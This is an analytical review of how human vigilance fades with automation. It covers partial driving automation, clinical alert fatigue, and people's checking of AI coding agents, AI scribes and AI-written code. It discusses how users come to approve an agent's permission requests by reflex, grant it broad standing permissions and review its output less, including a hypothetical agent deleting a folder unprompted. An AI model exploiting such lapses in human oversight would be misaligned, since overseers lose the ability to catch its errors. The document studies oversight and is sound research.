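Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, gave ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. Cameras recorded when drivers were disengaged, meaning they were handling a phone or the car's electronics, or had both hands off the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit organisation, ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's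 *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reports that disengagement was at first about equally common with and without automation. After a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to be disengaged as at the start. IIHS had first announced "more than twice", but revised the figure after finding errors and recoding the video.

IIHS also reports that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as they were at the start. That figure probably comes from a comparison with manual driving. In a later analysis of the same ten drivers, the odds of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month were 17.4 times the odds in manual driving and 9.6 times the odds with Pilot Assist in the first half. Even then, drivers had both hands off the wheel only 6.2% of the time.

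Drivers using only adaptive cruise control were no more disengaged than when they drove manually. This suggests that getting used to an unfamiliar car doesn't explain the whole change, and that having to steer kept people involved. The comparison is weak, though, because only four of the ten drivers still used cruise control on its own once they knew the car, and those four rarely used it.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two groups, making 29 drivers in all. The original ten became group A, so the larger study is only partly a new test of the first result. The researchers also added eating, grooming and handling objects to the distractions they counted. All the drivers had about 90 minutes of training, which for groups A and B emphasised where the system works and what its limits are, and for group C emphasised its benefits. The table shows the results for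 driving with Pilot Assist on motorways and similar roads.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Emphasis of training | Limits | Limits | Benefits |
| Software | Original | Steadier lane-keeping | Steadier lane-keeping, stronger warnings |
| Total hours with Pilot Assist | 2.6 | 3.0 | 25.9 |
| Time distracted, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Time distracted, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
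| Odds ratio, later against earlier weeks (95% interval) | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of distraction in two periods. For group A, 5.7% corresponds to odds of about 0.06 and 18.8% to odds of about 0.23, a ratio of 3.8. The estimate of 3.28 comes from a statistical model that accounts for repeated observations of the same driver. The interval around this estimate includes 1, so chance could explain the rise in group A, though less easily the rise in group B.

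At first, drivers in groups A and B were more careful with the automation than without it. In the first two weeks, group A's drivers were distracted for 12.1% of their manual driving and group B's for 12.8%, about twice their rates with Pilot Assist. By the second half of the month, both groups were more distracted with the automation than without it. Whether their early caution came from the training or from novelty, it didn't last long.

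These percentages come from very little driving. Drivers in groups A and B used Pilot Assist for an average of 16 and 18 minutes over the entire month, counting only the roads and speeds in the analysis. Group B's total for the last two weeks was about 36 minutes, and drivers were distracted for about nine of them. Nearly all of that distraction was eating, grooming or handling objects, and a few long meals at the wheel could account for it.

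It is also doubtful that drivers who relaxed within a few minutes were responding sensibly to evidence. A quarter of an hour without trouble may show that the car can hold its lane on an ordinary motorway, but it is almost no evidence of how the car would handle an emergency that might arise once in several hundred hours. They were probably judging the system by how smoothly it drove.

Some of the rise may be unrelated to automation. Group A's odds of distraction while driving manually also rose by 39%, and group C's by 53%, perhaps because people relaxed in a borrowed car full of cameras. The drivers still using Pilot Assist late in the month may also have been less cautious on average than those who first tried it. Reagan and colleagues think that some drivers tried it carefully, decided against it and stopped, which would raise average distraction among the remaining users even if nobody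 changed. Group B's use fell from 2.4 hours to 0.6. Studies of AI tools would have the same problem if careful users gave the tools up.

### Why group C does not settle the training question

The trial can't establish that teaching people a system's benefits makes them careless from the start, or that teaching its limits at least delays carelessness, because the groups differed in too many other ways.

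Volvo dealers updated the cars' software during routine maintenance, without the researchers asking for it. After the first update, the cars no longer stopped steering on some stretches, such as curves and exits without lane markings. The second update made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent. Group C drove only after both updates, so its drivers had a more capable system than group A's. The researchers had also required the first 20 drivers to commute five days a week with at least half an hour of motorway driving each way, but asked group C for at least 100 motorway miles a week.

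Group C's drivers may also have differed from the others in important ways to begin with. They held a phone for 9% of their driving time, compared with 1.9% in group A and 0.8% in group B, and spent far more time on hands-free calls. The automation may have caused some of this, since they used it more. But they were also somewhat more distracted when driving manually, at 15.2% in the first two weeks.

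Group C differed most from the other groups in how much its drivers used Pilot Assist. They averaged two hours each in the first two weeks, about seven times as much as drivers in the other groups did all month. If attention falls with hours of use, group C's attention could have declined as the others' did, but within the first few days. The study's two-week averages would then show only a high, flat level of distraction. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that high exposure to roads where the system works well may explain why group C was distracted so soon.

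Anyone measuring how a workplace checks AI output could make the same mistake. Suppose a manager first measures how often her team checks a tool's output two weeks after the tool arrives, and finds the same rate every month after that. Heavy users may have changed their habits before she began measuring, so the steady rate would not show that the team had kept its first practice. It would help to track checking by the number of outputs each person has handled instead of the weeks since the tool arrived.

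### Reminders that accept a nudge

Cars with partial automation usually give reminders to drivers who seem inattentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied these reminders with 14 people new to partial automation, who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. When it sensed none for a while, it displayed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message to apply slight force to the wheel. If the driver did nothing, it added sounds, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

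Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 reminders. They stopped 98% of these at the silent first stage. Another 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

The table shows how drivers' behaviour changed between the first week and the fourth. The figures for hands and eyes cover the first-stage reminders and the ten seconds before and after them.

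| Measure | Change from week 1 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 to 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 to 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 to 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel | 2.77 to 2.81 seconds |
| Time with no hands on the wheel | Up 33 percentage points |
| Time looking off the road (excluding the car's display) | Up 9 percentage points |

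Reminders got shorter, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned to respond faster. But drivers who had both hands off the wheel took just as long to put one back, and they took their hands off again about a second sooner once the reminder had stopped. Most likely, people learned which small movement would stop the reminder. Most nudged the wheel, some turned a dial on it, and in 126 cases drivers nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

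The reminders probably prevented some of the longest lapses. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one, and the driver with 12 of them became quicker to respond. People seem to have learned to avoid lockouts, which took the system away for the rest of a trip. But the trend mostly reflects that one driver's behavior over the month. No comparison group drove without reminders, so nobody knows how much attention would have fallen without them.

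The researchers coded video only around the reminders, so the study doesn't show whether drivers looked away more over whole trips. They also could not code eye movements in about a third of the first-stage cases, often because of darkness or sunglasses. Still, the higher rate of reminders per mile suggests that drivers left the wheel alone more often.

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, blames the lesson users took from the system, that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". Drivers learned how long they could ignore the attention reminder and what would make it stop, neither of which depends on how safely the car drives.

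If a prompt asked the policy team to tick "I have checked the sources", they would probably also learn to tick it without checking. A screen that requires staff to open a source is only slightly better, since they can open it and close it again. A request for the page number that supports the draft's main claim would be harder to answer without looking at the source, although people might ask the AI for that too. The more closely the required response resembles the check itself, the less room there is to learn an easier substitute.

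Prompts can also teach careful people to respond with a quick action instead of paying attention. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel before about half of the first-stage reminders, but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. An attentive driver who still gets a reminder every few miles has good reason to learn the quickest way to silence it. A prompt that appears on every draft, even when the user has just spent an hour on the sources, would have the same effect.

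### Doctors and a new alert

Hospital record systems interrupt doctors with warnings, such as those about drug interactions and overdue tests. Researchers call it alert fatigue when doctors respond less as alerts accumulate. The term covers two processes. Doctors may get used to a particular alert and gradually stop noticing it, which would be decay. Or they may get so many uninformative alerts at once that they can't pick out the useful ones. If overload is the cause, removing the useless alerts should restore doctors' attention, however long they have used the system.

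Embi and Leonard's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) shows the clearest gradual decline. For 36 weeks, it followed 178 doctors whose record system alerted them when a patient might suit a clinical trial. According to Health Data Management's *Study*, the doctors responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and 35% at the end.

The researchers estimated the fall at 2.7% per time period, but sources disagree about the length of that period. Health Data Management gives it as two weeks, and a later paper on alert fatigue gives it as one. Two weeks fits better. Starting from 50%, a steady 2.7% fall every two weeks would leave about 31% after 36 weeks, while the same fall every week would leave 19%.

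Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%. Doctors were still answering over a third of the alerts, so the response rate alone would have made the alert look more effective than it was. Their answers may have become perfunctory, like the drivers' nudges of the wheel. The doctors may also have run out of suitable patients, because a second alert about someone they have already considered for the trial doesn't help them.

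Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied how doctors responded to a new alert from its first day. A hospital campus in Singapore introduced it in March 2017 to make doctors decide whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, since catheters left in too long can cause infections. The alert looked different from others in the system. By December 2018, it had appeared 66,049 times to 1,152 doctors, who dismissed it 91.2% of the time. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds. The average time a doctor spent on an alert fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

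The 91.2% figure overstates how much the doctors neglected. The alert came back each time a doctor opened the patient's record until someone dealt with it, so one patient could account for many dismissals. Doctors acted on 5,813 alerts for 1,874 patients, an average of about three each, so most patients might have had a proper decision despite the dismissals. A doctor who opened the record to look up a blood test could also reasonably leave the catheter for the ward round.

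Shorter times are equally ambiguous, because a doctor who has already read the alert many times can recognise it in a second and still think about the catheter. The average was 57 exposures, so the doctors who reached sixty were also the heavier users.

To measure habit, Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a score that started at zero and changed after every alert:

H(next) = H + α(a − H)

Here H is the strength of the habit, a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α is the speed of learning. With α = 0.05, one of the three values they tried, H grows as in the earlier 5% example and passes 0.5 after 14 dismissals in a row. If the doctor then acts on a single alert, H falls only from 0.51 to 0.49.

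When a doctor's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds that they would dismiss the next alert were 64% to 81% higher. This pattern held for both interns and senior specialists. The analysis compared each doctor with themselves at other times, so lasting differences in carefulness between doctors can't explain it.

However, H is only a weighted record of past dismissals. Doctors who have recently dismissed alerts tend to dismiss the next one. Habit may be the reason, but it may also be that the same patient still needs the catheter, so the doctor dismisses the alert each time they open the record. Wang and colleagues controlled for several features of the patient and the doctor's exposure, but not for whether a catheter was still medically necessary. They say they can't establish cause.

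*Alert override as a habitual behavior* (Baysari and colleagues, 2017) proposes, on theoretical grounds, that overriding alerts gradually becomes a habit for doctors. Hospitals often use the share of alerts that doctors override to measure how irrelevant the alerts are. This assumes that doctors read an alert before rejecting it, which Baysari and colleagues think is unlikely when there are too many. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, a survey published in 2025, 55% of doctors admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them.

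A habit like this can survive because it is usually right. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by Slight and others that US doctors dismissed 57.6 million warnings about adverse drug events (harm caused by a medicine) in 2014. By the same estimate, about 5.5 million of these dismissals were inappropriate and led to about 196,600 adverse drug events. By those figures, more than 90% of the dismissals were justified, and there was about one adverse event for every 290 dismissals. A doctor could dismiss hundreds of warnings without seeing a bad result, and might never connect a patient's harm with a dismissed warning.

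### A clinic network where responses held up

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested the two explanations against each other using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics around New York. To see whether acceptance declined over time, they tracked how often 46 clinicians accepted six newly introduced reminders for vaccinations and other recommended care.

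Only the reminder for flu vaccinations in people over 65 showed the early peak and steady fall in acceptance that decay would produce. The fall probably reflects the season, since more patients have already had the vaccine by late winter. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined. The remaining three had no clear trend.

Several differences from the clinical-trial alerts could explain this:

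- The test was less sensitive. A typical clinician at these clinics accepted 19% of reminders. Declining at the rate that Embi and Leonard found, this would reach about 14% after six months, which would be hard to see in noisy monthly figures from 46 people.
- The clinicians may have been fatigued already. They had used the record system for years and typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new one in the usual format could have met an old habit of dismissal on its first day.
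- The reminders stayed useful. Each new patient may need a vaccination, while a trial alert loses its point once a doctor has considered most of the eligible patients.

If the second explanation is right, the absence of decline is not reassuring, because the early period that mattered was the first year of the record system, long before the study began. When a company adds an AI assistant to software that its staff already click through without reading, they may treat the assistant's output the same way.

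Ancker and colleagues found more support for overload. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The total number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

These are comparisons between clinicians, and ignoring reminders could cause some of the repeats as well as result from them. If a clinician ignores a reminder for an overdue vaccination, the vaccination is still overdue at the next visit, so the reminder returns.

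In the same records, when clinicians had overridden the first reminder about a patient, they overrode 87.9% of the repeats that year, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. This looks like very strong persistence, but the reason for the first decision often still applies. A patient who refused a vaccine in March may refuse it again in June, and a drug combination that was safe for her in spring is probably still safe in autumn. To show that the first response itself affected later ones, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the patient's circumstances the same.

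Removing useless alerts isn't a clean test of whether attention recovers either. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen without pharmacists reading the alerts more carefully. They had accepted seven of every 100 alerts. If the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, the same seven acceptances would be 14% of the remaining 50, and the override rate would be 86%. In the hospital that *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes, removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month did not significantly change what doctors prescribed. This is good evidence that the removed alerts had little effect on prescribing, but it doesn't show whether doctors then paid more attention to the others.

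### What happens after the first months

Few researchers have followed the same drivers for longer than a month. AAA Foundation's *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior* covers six to eight weeks. Drivers used partial automation more than 70% of the time throughout, with little change. After six weeks, they paid less attention to driving when the automation was on, at least on the simpler road. They were also less likely to use it when driving was demanding. Both results suggest that people distinguished between easy and hard conditions, which is closer to updating than to a general loss of vigilance. Mueller and colleagues don't know whether their drivers' behaviour had settled by week four, and mention ongoing research that follows Tesla owners in their own cars for longer.

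*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review, describes a study of two large US medical centres where doctors overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Acceptance therefore fell from 16.7% to 12.4%, or by about a quarter, over nine years. The response rate of Embi and Leonard's doctors fell by a slightly larger proportion in 36 weeks, though from a much higher starting point. Perhaps responses fall quickly at first and then level off, as Health Data Management reports they did for the trial alerts. But many doctors must have joined and left in nine years, and the alerts may have become less relevant, so the small decline could hide larger changes in either direction.

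### How closely cars and alerts resemble AI output

Partial automation is the closer parallel to most AI tools, because the machine does the work, a person is responsible for catching its mistakes, and the mistakes are rare. The parallel is closest when someone supervises an AI agent during tasks such as changing files or sending messages.

Watching the road in a partly automated car is less like reviewing a draft, because a driver who looks away can't go back and watch what she missed. A policy team can leave a draft until later, read only the riskiest ones, or ask a colleague to look. Checking each draft less might therefore do little harm in an office, but an equal loss of attention on a motorway would be dangerous.

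Drivers also get better feedback than policy advisers. They can usually feel the car drift or see it brake late, whereas an invented statistic in a briefing note may never be discovered. Drivers also risk their own lives if they miss an error. If their attention slips even under these conditions, there is little reason to expect policy advisers to stay vigilant when checking the sources in a minister's briefing.

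Medical alerts reverse the roles involved in checking AI output, because the computer checks the doctor's work. A doctor who dismisses an alert ignores a warning that has already appeared, whereas someone who skims an AI draft never starts checking it. The alert studies therefore apply best to warnings that a draft may contain errors and to permission requests from coding agents. They are a poor guide to how closely people read when nothing interrupts them.

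## Usage records from AI tools at work

Companies that run coding agents can log how programmers answer the agents' permission requests, which interrupt them much as drug warnings interrupt doctors. Hospitals and software teams also keep records of what people do with AI-drafted notes, messages and code. These records cover far more people than any experiment, all of them doing real work. But they mostly consist of clicks, edits and comments, and someone can read a draft carefully without leaving any record of it.

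### How a coding agent asks permission

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it shows the user each such action and waits for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people avoid these pauses, either by saving a rule that always allows a certain kind of command or by starting the agent with all permission checks switched off. Full auto-approval means the agent works through a session without any manual approval.

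A user who auto-approves everything can still watch the agent, interrupt it and read the finished code. Someone who manually approves 60 commands without reading them checks less than someone who auto-approves them all and then reads every changed line. The share of sessions with full auto-approval is therefore a poor measure of how often users check the AI's work.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

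Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares people who had used Claude Code for different numbers of sessions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

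Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users check later, but not necessarily less.

Another possible explanation is that experienced users check less, and interrupt more only because they give the agent harder tasks. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that harder tasks would naturally need more human input, and people in its data interrupt more often when a task is more complex. Anthropic already rates the complexity of tasks, so it could compare new and experienced users on tasks of similar difficulty, which would partly settle the question.

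Many interruptions aren't checks. In a sample of 500,000, people gave missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the mix of reasons is the same at every level of experience, interruptions to correct or inform Claude rose with experience from 1.6% of turns to 2.9%.

Interruptions per turn could also rise while interruptions per action fall. If a new user's turns contained 10 actions each and an experienced user's contained 30, the new user would interrupt once in 200 actions and the experienced user once in about 330. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", which seems a fair alternative to Anthropic's emphasis on the rise.

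### Who reaches 750 sessions

The comparison by experience can't show that anyone changed their habits, because the whole rise could come from users who don't auto-approve leaving. If 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and all of them reach 750 sessions, but only 30 of the other 80 do, the share who auto-approve goes from 20% to 40%. This is plausible because people who dislike approving each action may get more out of the tool if they auto-approve and may give up if they don't.

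The people who reached 750 sessions were unusual. Anthropic included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results 152 days later, so these people had averaged about five sessions a day, weekends included. They also reached 750 in the later months of the study, with newer models, so it is hard to separate the effect of their experience from that of a better tool.

Following the same accounts from sign-up would deal with the first problem. Anthropic can link requests across Claude Code sessions, so it could probably do this. A later usage report from Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. That averages fewer than two per person, which is too few to trace how people's practice developed.

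### Permission requests and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex. That may be right, but someone who read every request would also approve 97% if 3% were bad. The testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, which is better evidence of reflexive approval.

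The 39% is hard to reconcile with a general loss of interest in checking, because people who had stopped judging the agent's work would accept its plans too. However, the two rates measure different things. A user may reject a sound plan because she prefers a different one, while a request to run a test gives her little to have an opinion about.

Habit could explain the difference well, since permission requests are frequent, look alike and need only a quick response, whereas each plan is different and takes some reading. But a user who sensibly focused on the riskier decisions would behave the same way, because a bad plan can waste an hour of work and most commands are harmless.

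Rejected requests also matter for interpreting the earlier figures on interruptions. If a turn contains five requests, a number chosen only for illustration, a user who rejects 3% of requests will reject at least one in about 14% of turns. When she switches to full auto-approval, she can no longer make those rejections, and a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns might not make up for them. Nobody has published the combined rate of rejections and interruptions for new and experienced users.

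In its earlier article on auto mode, Anthropic gave the approval rate as 93%. The increase to 97% isn't good evidence that the habit of checking decayed, because the models had improved and many users had by then opted out of some of the requests.

### Standing permissions

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The checks were bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

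A standing permission locks in an early decision about checking. Suppose a programmer gets tired of approving the same Python test in her first week and allows all Python commands. In week forty, the agent runs a Python script that deletes a folder, and no request appears because the permission is still in her settings file. This happens even though she hasn't formed a habit of clicking "accept" and may care about checking as much as she ever did.

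Standing permission can also put a user in a learning trap, since she no longer sees the requests that might have made her reconsider. The permission is usually much broader than the evidence for it. Twenty harmless runs of a test are a good reason to let that test run without approval, but they are almost no evidence of what else the agent might do with Python.

Standing rules can outlast a change to the product, such as the switch to auto mode as the default. Claude Code ignores the broadest ones while auto mode is on but doesn't delete them, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

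The share of users with a standing shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The share would grow even if people's caution never changed, because a rule stays in place until somebody removes it, so the growth alone doesn't show a rapid loss of caution. If 2% of the users without a rule create one each week, and nobody joins, leaves or deletes a rule, the share rises by about one point a week from its June level. At that 2% rate, half of the people who start without a rule would have one after about 34 weeks.

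Anthropic doesn't report when people create their rules or how often they delete them, so it's unclear how much the rules matter for early practice. A rule created in someone's second year with the tool is not an early practice. Deleting a rule is easy, but the user has to remember that it exists.

### How much clinicians edit AI-drafted notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician edits and signs. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* gives the clearest figures on change over time, from a European health system. The median editing time was 84.0 seconds for notes from the first two months of use and 84.5 seconds for later ones. Clinicians left 42.4% of notes without a recorded edit in the first period and 41.2% in the second. (The median for all notes was 93 seconds. A combined median can't be higher than the medians of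 both parts, so the comparison over time must have used a different set of notes.)

This null result is evidence against a steady decline in editing after the second month. It is much weaker evidence against an early decline, because a two-month average would hide a sharp drop in the first week, as may have happened with the drivers in group C. Editing might also have stayed level because clinicians checked each note less but began using the scribe for harder consultations, which need more editing. Even if their checking habits were stable, that would be consistent with both lock-in and updating.

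The stability did not hold in another large rollout, where physicians accepted a larger share of the AI scribe's text as they gained experience over their first year. Either the scribe got better or the physicians grew less critical, but the share of text they kept doesn't show which.

A clinician may have read an unedited note closely and found nothing to change. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and found a verified failure in 24.8% of notes, even excluding invented identities and dates. If the European scribe had the same failure rate, a clinician who corrected every failure and changed nothing else would leave about 75% of its notes unedited. The actual share, 42%, is well below that. The important figure is how many faulty notes nobody edited, which can't be worked out from the editing records.

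Researchers can also lose the notes most relevant to checking when they clean their data. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied an AI scribe in 14 US emergency departments. Clinicians spent about as long editing AI-drafted notes as they spent on conventional ones, with a median difference of 0.17 minutes. But the researchers treated an editing time of zero as implausible for a note that contained text, and excluded such notes from the analysis. Some of these may have been recording errors, but others may have been notes that clinicians signed without editing.

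The same emergency departments would be a good place for such a study. About a year after the rollout, 202 clinicians were still active users and only 20 had dropped out, so departures would distort a comparison over time much less than they could for Claude Code. Kashiouris and colleagues did not assess the notes' accuracy or report whether editing changed as clinicians gained experience.

Differences between doctors are large enough to hide a modest trend. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a clinic pilot in which the average share of AI-written words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Specialty accounts for some of this range, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed far more than family doctors. The measure was available for only 960 of 7,545 notes. Even so, the group average could shift noticeably if a few heavy editors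 stopped using the AI scribe.

### Patient messages and code suggestions

Clinicians seem to be more selective with messages to patients. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* covers more than 55,000 patient messages over ten months, and clinicians used the available AI drafts about 20% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in real-world pilots and that drafts nearly always needed editing before being sent.

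*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital where clinicians used the AI draft as a template for 58% of messages. Those who kept a substantial part of the draft wrote their replies faster, but clinicians spent longer reading before they acted, so the total time hardly changed. The extra reading time is better evidence of checking than most of these records provide, although part of it may just be the time needed to read the draft as well as the message.

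People also treat routine and sensitive messages differently. The table shows what clinicians did with 22,157 messages that a telemedicine system suggested, according to *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system*.

| Type of message | Sent unchanged | Modified and sent | Not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminders | 90.4% | 7.5% | 2.2% |
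| Reminders of missing measurements | 77.6% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Abnormal values | 16.3% | 4.1% | 79.6% |

When clinicians used a suggestion, they modified it in one case out of five if it concerned an abnormal value, and in about one out of 35 if it concerned a missing measurement. As with Claude's plans and permission requests, the same people can accept one kind of output almost automatically and still scrutinise another. The average over all messages, 72.2% of which went out unchanged, does not show this difference.

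For code suggestions, the usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that a programmer accepts into her code. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) calls this initial rate misleading, because people often delete or rewrite what they have just accepted. Programmers accepted 49.1% of suggestions by the paper's stricter measure, which tries to exclude such cases. A programmer who accepts a suggestion to read it in place and then deletes it has checked it, but her acceptance still raises the initial rate, as if she had trusted the suggestion.

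Acceptance can also fall because the tool gets worse. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found lower acceptance among people with newer versions of their programming software. The researchers' industry partner explained that the model had learned from older code and suited the newer versions less well. A chart of acceptance by length of use would mix this effect with any change in the programmers. Neither study of code suggestions tracks how the same programmers' acceptance changes with experience.

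### Review of AI-written code in one company

Programmers usually submit their changes as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and comment on before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

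| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that received a written comment nearly halved, but the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, so the number that received a comment rose by roughly two thirds. The pool of reviewers grew by half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

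So the typical reviewer did not review less carefully, at least by this measure, but the same amount of attention had to cover much more code. This resembles the overload that Ancker and colleagues found in New York clinics more than decay. Comparisons within the same author and month support this, since AI-written pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

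The change will probably be hard to undo. Near the end of the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. If it now plans on three times its earlier output, it would need far more reviewers to return to the old share of human review, as in the case of the policy team that lost its eighth post.

Reviewing less may also have done the company little harm. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed flat, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that these measures miss many defects and that a growing volume of new work dilutes the share of reversals.

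### Public projects and conflicting trends

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to following individuals. It covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests in public projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

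Users leaving can't explain the rise in approval rates, because the study compares each person's reviews over time. Reviewers becoming more lenient overall can't easily explain it either, since approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation explains the rise better than a reasonable growth in trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that people who had only updated their trust would have kept inspecting just as closely.

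That argument is weak. A reviewer who has good reason to trust an agent also has good reason to inspect its work less. And if the code improved, as it may have when the agents were updated during 2025, reviewers would find fewer faults and approve more, however closely they read. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't exclude this explanation. They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but every reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to separate the two effects.

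Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged AI-written pull requests in their sample of public projects had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. This is some of the best evidence that lax early habits can improve, although projects that began using agents later may have been stricter from the start.

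Both findings could be true, since more pull requests may now get a review while each review is lighter. The studies also cover mostly different months. But Agarwal and colleagues show that the choice of definition can also reverse a result. In 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

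*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in public AI research projects. About 80% of those without detected AI use received a review, a rate that hardly changed from early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor. Among people who submitted very large numbers of pull requests, the review rate fell below 30%. A few prolific contributors can therefore make it seem that everyone has become less careful with AI-written code.

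Reviewers' accounts are more reassuring than most of the records. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of 200 substantive survey responses described deeper checks of AI-written code, often because it can look clean and still be wrong. One reviewer used to glance over routine code but now reads it "with maximum scrutiny". These accounts suggest a shift towards more checking, but they are self-reports, not measurements of how much reviewers checked or what share of errors they caught.

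### The record that is missing

No published record yet follows individual users from their first session and tests whether their early checking predicts the share of errors they catch later. Yu and colleagues follow individuals but measure approvals and comments, not missed errors. Each of Anthropic's testers faced a known error only once, and Anthropic did not report how they had worked in their first weeks with the tool.

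A company with linked accounts could record how each new user handles the first 50 permission requests, then test the same person with a harmless planted error six months later. If users who started carefully were more likely to catch the error, Heckman's warning would still apply, because the result could reflect differences between people rather than a lasting effect of early habits. Finding no relationship would be more informative, because it would suggest that neither early practice nor general carefulness does much to help people catch errors six months later.

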